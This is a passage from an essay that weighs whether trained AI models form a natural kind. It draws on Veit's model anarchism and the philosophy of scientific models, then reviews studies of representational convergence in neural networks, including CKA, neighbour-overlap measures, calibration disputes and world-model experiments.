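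| Has hidden layers of activations | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Applies the same small filter across a grid | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Each output changes the next input | no | no | no | yes | yes |

No property appears in every column, but every pair of systems shares at least one. This is a family resemblance in Wittgenstein's sense. The three networks form a fairly close group, in which the game-playing agent shares four properties with each of the image network and the language model, and those two share three. The linear model and the tree are more distant. They share two properties with each other, and each shares two with the image network but only one with the language model and one with the agent.

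### Is resemblance cheap?

Such counts depend on which properties the table lists, because any two things share some property. Suppose someone adds three rows: "trains in seconds", "fits on one printed page" and "needs almost no compute to run". The networks have none of these properties, but the linear model and the tree have all three, so their overlap rises from two to five, the highest in the table, even though the systems haven't changed.

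Philosophers have raised the same objection to the idea that scientific models work by being similar to their targets. Weisberg answers that the modeller's interpretation specifies the respects in which the model should match its target and how accurately, and Winsberg finds this convincing. Khosrowi, in *Getting Serious about Shared Features*, replies that Weisberg still has to explain what counts as sharing a feature. The features might have to be identical, close enough in quantity, or similar enough, and Khosrowi finds significant problems with each option. The table has this problem too, since the image network and the language model both get a "yes" for hidden layers even though their layers do different things.

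Weisberg's answer also helps less with trained networks. A modeller can decide what a map of the bay is for. A researcher who wants to know whether a circuit in one network will turn up in another can list the properties she cares about, but whether those properties occur together doesn't depend on her interests.

The better reply uses Boyd's property clusters, in which a common cause keeps the properties together. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) lists reproduction, shared ancestry and adaptation to a niche among the causes that do this for a species. By this standard, a property that two systems share should count toward grouping them only if the same cause produces it in both and tends to produce other properties with it.

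Much of the table fails this test. The three networks compute weighted sums, have hidden layers and let their inputs interact, but these are hardly three independent resemblances. Each layer passes weighted sums of the previous layer's activations through a nonlinear step, so one would expect the inputs to interact. The linear model computes a weighted sum, but it has no hidden layers and its inputs don't interact. Its weight for area has a meaning of its own, whereas a single weight in a deep network has no such simple relation to the output. The tree's inputs interact because of its splits, which the networks don't have. So a researcher has no reason to expect anything inside the language model to resemble the inside of the linear model or the tree.

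Labels may cause other similarities, and the clustering of vision models suggests that how a network learns affects its representations. But labels can shape little in a linear model, where they only set one weight per input. They might explain why two image networks are similar, but they don't make a decision tree similar to those networks.

The last row is the most misleading because the similarity it lists is not evidence that the language model plans, although the model might do so. A language model's output becomes part of the text it reads next, much as an agent's move changes the board. But during training, the language model only predicted text that already existed, while the agent learned from whether its moves led to a win.

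The three networks still form a class because all three are built in layers, which justifies trying the same tools, such as probes, on all of them. The image network and the agent form a narrower class because both apply filters across a grid. A researcher could therefore reasonably look for detectors of small local patterns in the agent's early layers, but she should not expect curve detectors, since a game board may contain no curves.

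The strongest common cause is direct descent. Developers often make a new model by fine-tuning an existing one, which means training it further from its current weights. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on Hugging Face, found that models in the same fine-tuning family are significantly more alike than random pairs. Models of the same generation were especially similar, and the overall pattern did not fit standard models of genetic inheritance. Shared attributes don't establish that two models share circuits, but a fine-tuned model starts with all of its parent's circuits, so a researcher who has found a circuit in the parent has an excellent reason to look for it in the fine-tuned model.

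The three extra rows still pass the test of common cause, however. Small models train quickly, fit on a page and cost little to run, all because they have few parameters. These properties cluster together, so someone who learns that a model fits on one page can expect it to be cheap. "Small model" is therefore a good class for planning a computing budget, though a bad one for finding circuits. Asking for a common cause rules out arbitrary classes but leaves several legitimate ones, and the choice between them depends on what the researcher wants to predict.

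## The view that models should be classified case by case

If the right way to sort models depends on what a researcher wants to predict, perhaps nobody should look for fixed types. In *Model anarchism*, Veit (2023) defends a similar view of science, arguing that the things scientists call models are too diverse, too dependent on context and useful for too many purposes to form a unified kind. He concludes that philosophers can't say anything both general and useful about what models are or how they produce knowledge, even if they divide models into types. Veit does not discuss trained networks.

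The name of the thesis is a tribute to Paul Feyerabend, whose *Against Method* (1975) attacked the idea that all good science follows one method. Veit reads Feyerabend's slogan "anything goes" as a joke about the horror that believers in a single method might feel when they see how scientists have actually worked, rather than as a licence to do whatever one likes. In the same spirit, Veit wants philosophers to stop treating "model-based science" as a single subject.

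Philosophers once treated a scientific theory as a collection of sentences. Some later proposed that a theory is a set of models, in the logician's sense of abstract structures. Then philosophers such as Nancy Cartwright and Ronald Giere looked more closely at what scientists build and use, and the word "model" came to cover far more. The examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* include inflationary models in cosmology, the double helix and general-equilibrium models of an economy. Most philosophers who write about such models think they share at least one feature, that scientists use them to represent something, but Veit rejects even this.

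### Whether all models are representations

Paul Teller gave the most permissive form of the common view, that anything can be a model as long as someone uses it to represent something. Veit objects that this is both too broad and too narrow.

The view that models are representations is too broad, because it admits almost anything as a model and explains very little. Philosophers disagree about what representing consists in. Some think that a model must have the same structure as its target, and others that it need only be similar. Until they settle this, saying that a good model represents its target well does not explain what representing it well involves.

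Veit takes much of this objection from *Black Holes, Black Scholes, and Prairie Voles* (O'Connor and Weatherall 2016), an essay review of Weisberg's *Simulation and Similarity*. In a passage Veit quotes, O'Connor and Weatherall find it implausible that a mouse exposed to radon gas, which scientists use to study human cancer, has the same basic relation to that cancer as the Black–Scholes formula has to traders' expectations about market volatility. They say an account loose enough to cover both cases might as well define a model as a "thing".

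This argument works well against the claim that representation explains why models succeed, but less well against using representation only to define what a model is. Defining a medicine as anything people take to treat an illness doesn't explain why aspirin works, but it does distinguish aspirin from gravel. Veit would reply, correctly, that philosophers wanted more than a definition. Many hoped that a good account of representation would explain how science produces knowledge.

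Veit thinks the definition is too narrow because some models serve their purpose without representing any real target. His first example, from Cartwright, is the harmonic oscillator, a model in which a force pulls a body back towards its resting point and grows in proportion to the body's distance from that point. Giere thinks the model represents the motion of real pendulums, but Cartwright denies that it does so even approximately. She adds that the corrections needed to make it fit real pendulums often don't come from the theory and may even conflict with it. She calls such models interpretive because they give a concrete form to a theory's abstract concepts. Veit thinks much work on rational agents in economics is similar, since economists who build these models are often trying to make ideas such as consistent preference precise rather than to describe how people shop.

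His second example is Evelyn Fox Keller's distinction between models *of* a system and models *for* doing something to it. CRISPR-Cas systems, which biologists use to edit genes, belong in the second group.

Veit concedes that interpretive models and models for intervention may contain representations, but he argues that focusing on them won't reveal what the models contribute to science. This is weaker than the claim that some models are not representations at all, and it makes his two objections similar. Even if every model contains representations, they might not be what makes any of the models useful.

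Veit doesn't want another general account in its place. Tarja Knuuttila describes models as artefacts used to gain knowledge, and Guilherme Sanches de Oliveira wants philosophers to stop explaining models through representation. Veit has some sympathy with both, but thinks each repeats the original mistake of offering a single account of all models.

### Why Veit rejects finer types as well

One natural response is to divide models into types, as Weisberg did with concrete, mathematical and computational models. O'Connor and Weatherall argue that the boundaries between types blur when one looks at particular cases. According to Veit, their cases include the Lotka–Volterra model and the scale model of San Francisco Bay, both of which Weisberg uses to illustrate his types. Their other hard cases include model organisms, the double-helix model of DNA and the replicator dynamics, an equation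 for how strategies spread in a population.

Weisberg counts the Sakoda–Schelling model of segregation as computational. But Thomas Schelling's original version used dimes and nickels moved by hand on a chessboard, so it looks like a concrete model. Someone could also write its rules as mathematics. People draw the same lesson from every version, that mild preferences about neighbours can produce strongly divided neighbourhoods. Knowing which of Weisberg's types the model belongs to therefore does little to explain why it is useful.

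O'Connor and Weatherall accept that a philosopher could fit every model into three types by adding enough subdivisions. They object that the features models share are not the ones that matter, and that this becomes clearer as one studies more examples.

Veit turns this objection into an argument against typologies in general. Similarities between models are easy to find, but he thinks a model's differences from other models, together with the setting in which scientists use it, are more likely to explain its success. A typology groups models only by their similarities, so it leaves out the facts that would explain their success. Adding finer types doesn't solve this problem, because they will always leave out further differences.

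A model's use affects how people should judge it. *What are General Models About* contrasts Schelling's segregation model with the logistic growth model in ecology, in which a population grows quickly at first and then levels off. Ecologists value the logistic model partly because it applies to many actual populations. Social scientists value Schelling's model because it helps them understand the basic dynamics of segregation, not because it matches the history of each city, so they shouldn't reject it for failing to reproduce a map of Chicago.

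Veit also thinks that general accounts do harm. He says he has often met modellers at philosophy conferences who had come to believe that their fields used too many methods and wanted philosophers to tell them which to drop. In earlier work on model pluralism, he gives economics as a warning. Milton Friedman held that only predictive power matters in science, and Veit thinks few economists read much methodology beyond Friedman and Karl Popper. An economist who followed Friedman's rule would discard models that predict poorly but reveal something about how complex systems behave.

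Veit's thesis is only that a model's membership of a type doesn't explain anything. He doesn't deny that models exist or that they have features in common, and he wants philosophers to keep studying particular models, such as John Maynard Smith's Hawk–Dove model of conflict between animals. He also accepts that finer taxonomies improved on the search for a single essence, though he regards this as progress towards his own position.

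One gap in this argument is that narrower categories can be sound even when the broad category containing them is not. Botanists can sort the plants in a weedy flower bed into species, although "weed" has no botanical definition and means roughly any plant that a gardener doesn't want. Someone could likewise distinguish types of model without a general view of what a model is, though Veit says it is hard to see how.

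The other gap is in the contrast between similarities and differences, because a feature that sets one model apart from most others may be shared by a whole class. For example, whales differ from sharks in breathing air, which they have in common with dolphins. So even if differences explain success, a typology could record them. It matters little that no typology would record them all. The category of acids leaves out each acid's colour and price, but a chemist can still use it to predict what will happen when she adds a base.

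### Khosrowi's objection and Veit's reply

Khosrowi argued for types before Veit's paper appeared, in response to Teller. Teller had argued that only the details of a particular project can settle what it means for a model to be similar enough to its target. Khosrowi found this unsatisfactory and thought that even fairly coarse types could specify how closely, and in what respects, a model must match its target to succeed.

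Veit replies that Khosrowi assumes this without arguing for it. He points out how much of the passage depends on the word "seems", and observes that intuitions about such things have often been wrong. In his earlier preprint, *Model Anarchism* (2020), he reports that Teller told him in conversation that he did not accept the radical conclusion either, because one can classify things without strictly defining them. Khosrowi had therefore criticized a position that Teller did not hold, but that Veit went on to adopt.

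Veit's complaint is fair to the two sentences he quotes but not to the rest of Khosrowi's article, which goes on to give examples. Social scientists use structural equation models, which describe how a set of variables affect one another, to predict the size of an intervention's effect. Khosrowi argues that for this purpose the model often has to match the relevant parts of the real mechanism exactly, and its parameters must be accurate too. For a qualitative causal model of the same subject, it may be enough to include the main causes and correctly show whether each one raises or lowers the outcome.

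According to Khosrowi, these requirements are the same whether researchers are studying the effect of class size on pupils, a medical treatment on varied patients, or insecticide-treated bed nets on malaria. How accurate the model has to be depends mostly on the type of model and the type of goal, not on anything particular to classrooms. Veit's paper doesn't discuss these examples.

They show that Khosrowi was doing more than reporting an intuition, but not that his types work. He describes what each type would plausibly need but doesn't check whether models that meet the requirement succeed more often than those that don't. He also leaves open how much general accounts can explain and how much must come from the details of each case.

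Veit could say that Khosrowi has already conceded the main point, since his types combine a kind of model with a purpose, and a purpose is part of the context. Their real disagreement is about whether context can be general. Veit writes as if it were always particular, so that explaining a model's success by its context rules out explaining it by a type. Khosrowi has the stronger argument here, because a purpose that recurs in schools, hospitals and malaria control is a general feature of many contexts.

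He also notices a problem that affects both approaches. Some economists model financial markets by simulating traders who learn and copy one another's strategies. Nobody knows how closely the simulated traders' learning speed must match that of real traders, because the economists built the model partly to find out how such markets work. General types give little guidance here, and neither do the details of the case, because nobody understands the relevant ones yet.

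Veit says that the burden of proof must lie with those who deny the radical diversity of models, and he states openly in his preprint that he is trying to shift it to them. This seems right for any particular typology. A philosopher who proposes three types of model should show that knowing a model's type helps someone predict or explain something. Philosophers have also long failed to agree on what a model is, which gives some reason for pessimism.

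But Veit denies that useful typologies exist, even fine-grained ones. That is a stronger claim than saying the case for them is unproven, and it needs its own support. The diversity of models isn't enough, since entomologists successfully classify hundreds of thousands of beetle species. Veit's claim is also easier to refute than Khosrowi's. Khosrowi needs only some types that work, so a failed typology does little damage to his view, whereas a single successful one would be a serious problem for Veit's.

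### A difference of degree

One of the paper's reviewers asked Veit why his argument doesn't also apply to "explanation" and "experiment". Those words cover very different things too, and philosophers responded by giving more pluralist accounts of them rather than concluding that there was nothing to give an account of.

He answers that models have far less family resemblance than explanations do. Explanations in different sciences have enough in common, he says, to make a general account at least conceivable. Scientists within a discipline also agree fairly well on what they mean by "theory" or "hypothesis", but biologists and psychologists lack even this minimal agreement about "model".

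This answer makes the thesis a claim about degree. Veit thinks that general study becomes worthwhile above some level of resemblance, and that experiments reach that level but models don't. He doesn't say how to measure resemblance or where the threshold lies. A randomised drug trial and a collision in a particle accelerator are both experiments, but it is far from obvious that they have more in common than a climate simulation and a housing market simulation do.

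His evidence about disagreement within disciplines doesn't fill the gap, because it concerns how people use a word. Jewellers mostly agree on what to call jade, though the name covers two different minerals. Astronomers argued for years about whether to call Pluto a planet, but their disagreement wasn't evidence of how similar Pluto is to Mars.

Veit's earlier position makes the threshold harder to place. In *Model Pluralism*, he described his view as "a general account of models, modeling, and model-based science". One of its theses was that scientists need several models to understand almost any aspect of a phenomenon. If that is true, it is a general fact about models, and a useful one for an economist who relies too heavily on one model. Veit may have changed his mind, but even in the later paper he holds that context explains the success of models across the sciences, which is also a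 fairly general claim.

One could measure how useful a type is by how much knowing it improves predictions about its members. For example, if knowing only that a model is a structural equation model intended to predict the size of an effect helps someone guess how badly an error in one parameter will damage the results, then the type is useful, even if its members differ in other ways. Such tests are difficult for scientific models in general, because success means different things for a climate simulation and Schelling's chessboard model. Trained networks are easier to test, since a researcher can train many of them and examine their internals.

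### Applying the argument to trained models

A brief search found nobody who applies model anarchism to trained networks. The following is an inference from Veit's argument, and he might not accept it.

The half of his argument about representation doesn't apply to trained models. It is an objection to a definition of scientific models, and we don't need that definition to say what a trained model is. An image classifier would still be a trained model if nobody ever used it to represent anything.

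His case against typologies could carry over to AI systems, but it is much weaker at the outset because they have more in common. A laboratory mouse and the Black–Scholes formula share no material, origin or mathematical form. Neural networks share a layered mathematical form, and any two transformers are more alike still. Developers also train most neural networks in much the same way, by repeatedly adjusting the weights in the direction that reduces the error.

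A shared mathematical form can be misleading. In biology, the replicator equation describes strategies that spread because the animals using them leave more offspring. Economists can use the same equation to describe people learning which strategies work better. Reproduction and learning are different processes, so a finding about one may not apply to the other.

This problem is smaller for trained networks. The replicator equation describes a process among animals or traders, whereas a network's equations, with their weights filled in, specify the computation that interpretability researchers are trying to explain. Two networks with identical weights and architecture therefore compute in the same way, even if a hospital uses one and a bank uses the other. Networks with the same architecture but different weights might compute differently, because the architecture only narrows the possibilities.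 Experiments are needed to find out how much similar training narrows them further.

Context is harder to dismiss, but the word can mean several things. If it means the organisation using the network, it has little bearing on circuits, because a different user may supply different inputs but the weights stay the same. If it means the input, Veit's view has more support. Researchers have found that a circuit explaining a model's behaviour on one version of a task often fails to explain it on another, though they can measure how often this happens. If it means the purpose of the person asking, some accounts of explaining AI hold that a good explanation depends on who wants it and why, but this concerns the choice of explanation more than what is inside the network.

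*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) comes closest to applying this view to AI. It argues that applied machine learning models are "radically contextual", and that a model trained at one organisation can't be assumed to perform at another. It extends this argument even to foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, on the grounds that only their low-level representations transfer, such as visual features and patterns of syntax, and not the fit between a model, an organisation and the decisions that people there have to make.

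This distinction may matter a great deal to a company that wants to buy a system. For interpretability, however, the paper concedes most of what Veit would need. Visual features and syntactic patterns are among the main things researchers look for inside networks, and if these transfer between contexts, a taxonomy of them could too.

A more specific reason for caution is that an accurate generalisation can become inaccurate when an intervention changes the structure of the system it describes. Trott discusses this point, made by the philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. Steel's example is an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that allowed farmers to grow two rice crops a year instead of one. Someone who understood the village perfectly before the project might still have failed to predict life there afterwards.

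Developers also redesign their systems, and a finding about attention heads will no longer apply if a redesign removes the attention layers. Further training is a less drastic change, but it can alter the circuits already present in the original model. So researchers have good reason to recheck their findings after such changes. Doing so is very different from treating every network as a new case, since Steel's point depends on being able to say which changes are likely to matter.

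Veit's argument is much stronger against "AI system" in the wide sense. The label can cover a hand-written theorem prover as well as anything fitted to data, and fitted models themselves vary widely. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) lists neural networks, graphical models, decision trees and support vector machines as separate types, which differ in how they extract patterns from data. Graphical models represent how variables depend on one another as a network, and support vector machines classify items by finding the boundary that best separates two groups. These systems share a name partly because the people who built them belonged to one field. Veit makes a very similar claim about models in science, attributing their apparent unity to the way scientists talk.

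The same paper argues that the narrower types also have a social side. Researchers who commit to one type choose their problems accordingly, and when enough of them do, the discipline and its resources change. Someone sympathetic to Veit could take this as evidence that the types follow research communities rather than the systems themselves. But a type with a social history can still be informative, since knowing that a system is a decision tree, for example, is enough to rule out probing it.

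Trott's experiment with Pythia counts against model anarchism about trained networks, which implies that knowing a network's class should barely help predict what is inside it. Someone who had studied a few of his training runs could have predicted well when previous-token heads would emerge in the others, but less well where they would. Pythia is a single family of models with a common training recipe, so it is about as favourable a case for types as one could choose. The experiment refutes the view that no class of networks supports any useful generalisation, but it doesn't show how wide such a class can be.

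Someone who took the case-by-case view literally would also have trouble starting work on a new model. Researchers have to choose their tools and decide what to look for before they know anything about the model's internal workings. They will probably begin with whatever worked on similar models, so they must first decide which models count as similar.

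## Do different networks form the same representations?

One way to judge whether models are similar is to run them on the same inputs and compare their activations. These are lists of numbers, but researchers can't compare them position by position, because the same position in two networks' lists has no particular connection, and the lists often differ in length. So they compare relations between inputs, such as which ones each network represents similarly. Huh and colleagues did this to argue that capable networks converge, and much of the later dispute is about how to make these comparisons.

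### Two measures of similarity

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, uses every pair of inputs. A researcher computes each network's kernel, the table of inner products between its vectors, and centres it, which removes whatever all the inputs have in common. If K_A and K_B are the two centred tables,

CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries. Dividing by the overall size of each table keeps the score between 0 and 1 and ensures that doubling the length of all of one network's vectors doesn't change it.

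Mutual nearest neighbours uses much less information. For each input, the researcher lists the k closest inputs in each network and counts how many appear on both lists. The score is the fraction shared, averaged over all inputs. It depends only on which inputs are neighbours, not on how close they are.

The numbers in this example are invented. Two networks each represent six pictures using one number per picture, so the distance between two pictures within a network is the difference between their numbers.

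| Picture | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 0 | 0 |
| Wolf | 1 | 1 |
| Mug | 5 | 10 |
| Teapot | 6 | 11 |
| Car | 10 | 5 |
| Truck | 11 | 6 |

With k = 1, the overlap is 1, because both networks pair the beagle with the wolf, the mug with the teapot and the car with the truck. With k = 2, the beagle's neighbours are the wolf and the mug in network A, but the wolf and the car in network B. Each of the other pictures also has only one of its two neighbours in common between the networks, so the overlap is 6 out of 12, or 0.5.

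Some overlap would occur by chance. If network B's neighbours were random, each of network A's neighbours would have a k in n − 1 chance of appearing on B's list, where n is the number of pictures. The expected overlap is therefore 0.2 for k = 1 and 0.4 for k = 2, so the score of 0.5 is hardly better than chance. The CKA of these two networks is 0.26, and shuffling the pictures would give 0.2 on average. The networks match completely on close resemblances and barely at all on the wider layout, so someone could reasonably say either that they have the same representation or that they don't.

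Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pairs of images and captions and ten neighbours, so the score expected by chance is about 0.01. Their best score between a vision model and a language model was 0.16, about sixteen times chance, which means the two models shared fewer than two of every ten neighbours.

### Why raw scores grow with size

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić show that the representations of larger networks can appear more similar even if they are unrelated.

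Part of the problem is that when vectors have many dimensions and there are few inputs, unrelated vectors tend to be nearly perpendicular. Each input is then about equally dissimilar to every other input in both networks, which is enough to make the two kernels match. Gröger and colleagues confirmed this by showing that raw CKA on random numbers rose with the number of dimensions. Neighbour overlap largely avoids this problem because its chance level depends only on k and the number of inputs, both of which the researcher chooses.

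Deeper networks also have more chances of getting a high similarity score by luck. Researchers rarely know in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring luck directly. They shuffle the captions, so that each image gets one at random, then recompute the score for every pair of layers and keep the best, just as they did with the real captions. After many shuffles, they set a threshold that chance scores exceed only about 5 per cent of the time. Raw scores at or below the threshold become zero, and the rest are rescaled so that a perfect match still scores 1:

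calibrated score = (raw score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 would become 0.20.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same benchmark as Huh and colleagues. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. For neighbour overlap, it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that depends mainly on short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the models seem to match in which inputs are neighbours but not in how close those neighbours are. Video and language models gave a similar result, although the trend in neighbour overlap appeared only with the larger video models.

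Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. This is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, since networks with identical kernels must have the same neighbours but can share neighbours while differing in everything else. Their evidence against global convergence is incomplete. A correlation of 0.45 isn't zero, and they say they report whether calibrated evidence for convergence is present, not proof either way.

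Some researchers also disagree about the effect of width. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy object that real representations are far from random numbers. They think a network represents an input roughly as a sum of directions, one for each of the input's attributes. A wider network has more room to keep these directions from interfering with one another, so the representations of wide networks might really be more similar. Gröger's calibration doesn't depend on who is right, because it shuffles the models' actual vectors.

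Bangachev and colleagues' account would also explain why networks can agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. Two inputs are neighbours if they share enough attributes, which is a fact about the inputs, but the distance between them also depends on how much weight each network gives each attribute. In support, they report that features extracted with sparse autoencoders often align better across models than the activations they came from. They also found that language models and text-embedding models, which turn text into a single vector, agree more about common words than about rare ones, as one would expect if a shortage of data made representations noisy.

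### Whether global convergence really disappears

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the calibration itself can remove the trend in CKA. The chance level of CKA varies between layers and is highest in layers whose activations spread over many directions. Gröger and colleagues base their threshold on the best score in each shuffle, so it tends to follow the pair of layers with the highest chance level, even if the real match is between other layers.

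Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a small language model has a raw score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.40, and a larger one has a raw score of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.50. Their calibrated scores are 0.17 and 0.10. The larger model matches the vision model better, but its calibrated score is lower because some of its layers have more spread-out activations.

Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language model. The table gives the correlation between a language model's size and its similarity to vision models, averaged over the vision models.

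| Family | Raw CKA, best pair of layers | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend vanished or reversed in the first three families, where the threshold grew at least as fast as the raw score. It remained in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster. When Shi and colleagues instead fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of each network, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. A corrected version of CKA, whose chance level is zero for every pair of layers, also kept its trend.

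This is a good reason to doubt that calibration has ruled out global convergence, but weak evidence that it happens. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. Shi and colleagues also registered a prediction that the trend would drop in Pythia, but it didn't.

Their most worrying result concerns how researchers prepare the activations. Huh and colleagues clip extreme values before normalising the vectors. With clipping, both CKA and neighbour overlap rose with size among the BLOOMZ models at middle depth, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.84. When Shi and colleagues normalised the vectors without clipping, the correlations became −1.00 and −0.92. So this minor technical choice can reverse even the trend in neighbour overlap, which both sides of the dispute accept.

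### Structure, distance and scale

Gröger and colleagues compared a local measure of which inputs are close with global measures of how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this comparison changes both the scale and the property being measured. The paper separates relational structure (which inputs are linked to which) from metric geometry (the lengths of those links) and measures each at both local and global scales.

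For relational structure at the global scale, they use the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. In the six-picture example, network A's tree runs from beagle to wolf to mug to teapot to car to truck. Network B's runs from beagle to wolf to car to truck to mug to teapot. The trees share three of their five links.

You and colleagues calibrated their scores as Gröger's group did and found that tree overlap beat chance in all 204 pairs of vision and language models. It also generally rose with model size, much as neighbour overlap did. Then they gave shared links less credit the more their lengths differed. The drop in scores is uninformative because this rule guarantees it, but the trend with size also flattened as the rule became stricter, at both scales. They found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and text models. They conclude that structure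 converges locally and globally, while distances converge much less.

Shi and colleagues dispute the global part. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the example, the three links the trees share are the three close pairs, and the links that determine the wider layout are all different. Among real vision and language models, about 88 per cent of the shared links joined nearest neighbours. The other links matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs of models, but this matching was not shown to increase with model size. Tree overlap is therefore mostly another measure of local agreement.

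These studies can all be accurate about the same models, because they set networks tests of different difficulty. Shi and colleagues arrange the tests in an order. One test is stronger than another if every pair of networks that passes the first must also pass the second. In simplified form, starting with the strongest, the networks might have to agree on:

- all distances between inputs
- all distances, apart from a difference in overall scale, which is what a perfect CKA score requires
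- the order of all distances, from the closest pair of inputs to the most distant
- either the nearest neighbours of each input or the minimum spanning tree

The last two tests are on separate branches, since passing either doesn't guarantee passing the other. Shi and colleagues call the arrangement a lattice. The Platonic hypothesis, in its idealised form, implies agreement at the top of the lattice, but the main evidence for it is neighbour overlap, which is near the bottom.

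Vision and language models differ in which distances are larger, as well as in how much some distances are stretched relative to others. Stretching alone would be a fairly mild difference, because the networks would still rank all the distances in the same order. Shi and colleagues found that allowing for such stretching explained almost none of the remaining difference between the models.

Neighbour overlap also depends on the number of inputs. According to Shi and colleagues, *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke and colleagues, 2026) found that it falls sharply on larger sets of images and captions unless k grows in proportion. This is partly because the ten nearest neighbours among 16,000 photographs are much closer than the ten nearest among 250, so agreeing on them requires finer distinctions. In Shi and colleagues' own test, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from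 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. But the chance level fell even faster, so the overlap rose from about twice chance to about fourteen times chance. The fall therefore doesn't mean that the agreement was an accident.

### Untrained networks

Similarity between two trained networks might not come from training. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested this with 14 language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They gave the models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness, and recorded the activations at the last token of each problem. The average CKA between two trained models was 0.612. Between models with random, untrained weights it was 0.864. (They also studied two models of 70 and 72 billion parameters, but only to check a separate result about difficulty.)

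Usama and Chang infer that transformers start out similar because they share an architecture and become less similar with training, which is the opposite of what the Platonic hypothesis predicts.

Their scores are raw, and the models' vectors have more dimensions than there were problems. Gröger and colleagues would expect inflated CKA under these conditions. But this can't be the whole explanation, because neighbour overlap was also higher for untrained models (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435), and its chance level here is below 0.01.

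The inference about architecture is harder to accept because all 14 models are transformers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the architecture from the effect of the problems themselves. An untrained network may do little more than scramble its input, in which case two problems with similar wording could end up close together whatever the architecture. A trained network might group the same problems by subject. The 0.612 would then reflect a different similarity that the models learned, rather than what is left of the 0.864. Comparing untrained transformers with untrained networks of other architectures would help to settle whether the architecture is responsible.

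The experiment also doesn't test the Platonic claim that trained models become more alike as they become more capable. It does show that a high raw score between two transformers is poor evidence that they have learned the same thing.

Usama and Chang also looked at where in the network the similarity occurs. At each layer they trained a probe to predict whether the model would answer correctly, and they divided the network at the first layer where the probe beat chance. Average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models converge in how they process their input but not in how they reason. The figures support the claim about input processing, but the claim about reasoning is less certain. The last layers help determine the next token, and the models have different token vocabularies, so those layers might differ even in models that reasoned in the same way.

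Usama and Chang found that the models were more alike on problems that at most four of them solved (0.897) than on those that at least ten solved (0.830), and the gap was about as large when they added the two biggest models. This is odd, because if networks converge by representing the world correctly, we would expect them to agree most where they get the answer right. The models did follow that pattern in mathematics, with 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the result and say that it needs independent testing.

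### World models

Most of this evidence comes from models that process pictures or text. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, studied world models, which predict how an environment will change after an action. In each model, a frozen image encoder turned the current view into vectors, and a six-layer transformer, the predictor, learned to predict the vectors for the next view. They kept the predictor's design the same but varied the encoder, using several transformers and one convolutional network, ResNet. The five simulated tasks included finding a way through a maze and pushing an object into place.

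They measured each predictor's neighbour overlap with a reference predictor, chosen because it planned well. Over ten passes through the training data, predictors with the transformer encoders SigLIP and MAE became more like the reference in most tasks, but the predictor with the ResNet encoder didn't.

Li and colleagues tested whether the predictors had simply inherited this similarity from their encoders. After one pass through the data, overlap between predictors was usually lower than overlap between their encoders. Overlap between predictors then often rose again, but the predictors did not generally become more like their own encoders. Learning to predict the same environment therefore seems to have produced some of the similarity.

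The ResNet-based model's low overlap could be due to lack of skill or to its encoder's architecture or training. The Platonic hypothesis predicts that weak models will be less aligned, and in the pushing task this model succeeded in only 26 per cent of trials, against 90 per cent for the reference. But in the maze it succeeded in 76 per cent, slightly more than three larger relatives of the reference model, and its overlap was still the lowest. This suggests that the encoder's architecture or training is the cause, although one convolutional encoder is too few to be sure.

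Li and colleagues also joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, with a small trained adapter between them. In the maze, these hybrids succeeded in 72 to 90 per cent of trials. In a harder task, where the agent has to get past a wall, some hybrids succeeded in more than 60 per cent of trials. Those that began with the MAE-based layers almost always failed.

The study extends the evidence from networks that recognise things to networks that predict them, but its inputs are still images and it covers only one predictor design. The overlap also did not rise steadily with longer training.

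Studies of models of atoms and materials have produced conflicting results. According to Shi and colleagues, Edamadaka and colleagues (2025) found strong alignment between models when they averaged features over whole structures, while Li and Walsh (2026) found almost no overlap between models when they compared the neighbours of single atoms. Shi and colleagues think the two groups may have applied different tests, and propose running both tests on the same samples.

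### What would distinguish a kind from a family

Researchers can judge whether networks count as a kind by comparing their agreement with that of two networks that differ only in their random seed, since no fixed score marks the threshold. If AI models form one kind with respect to their representations, networks with different architectures, data and objectives should approach this level of agreement as they become more capable. If they form a loose family, agreement should fall whenever the architecture, data or objective changes, and greater capability should not restore it.

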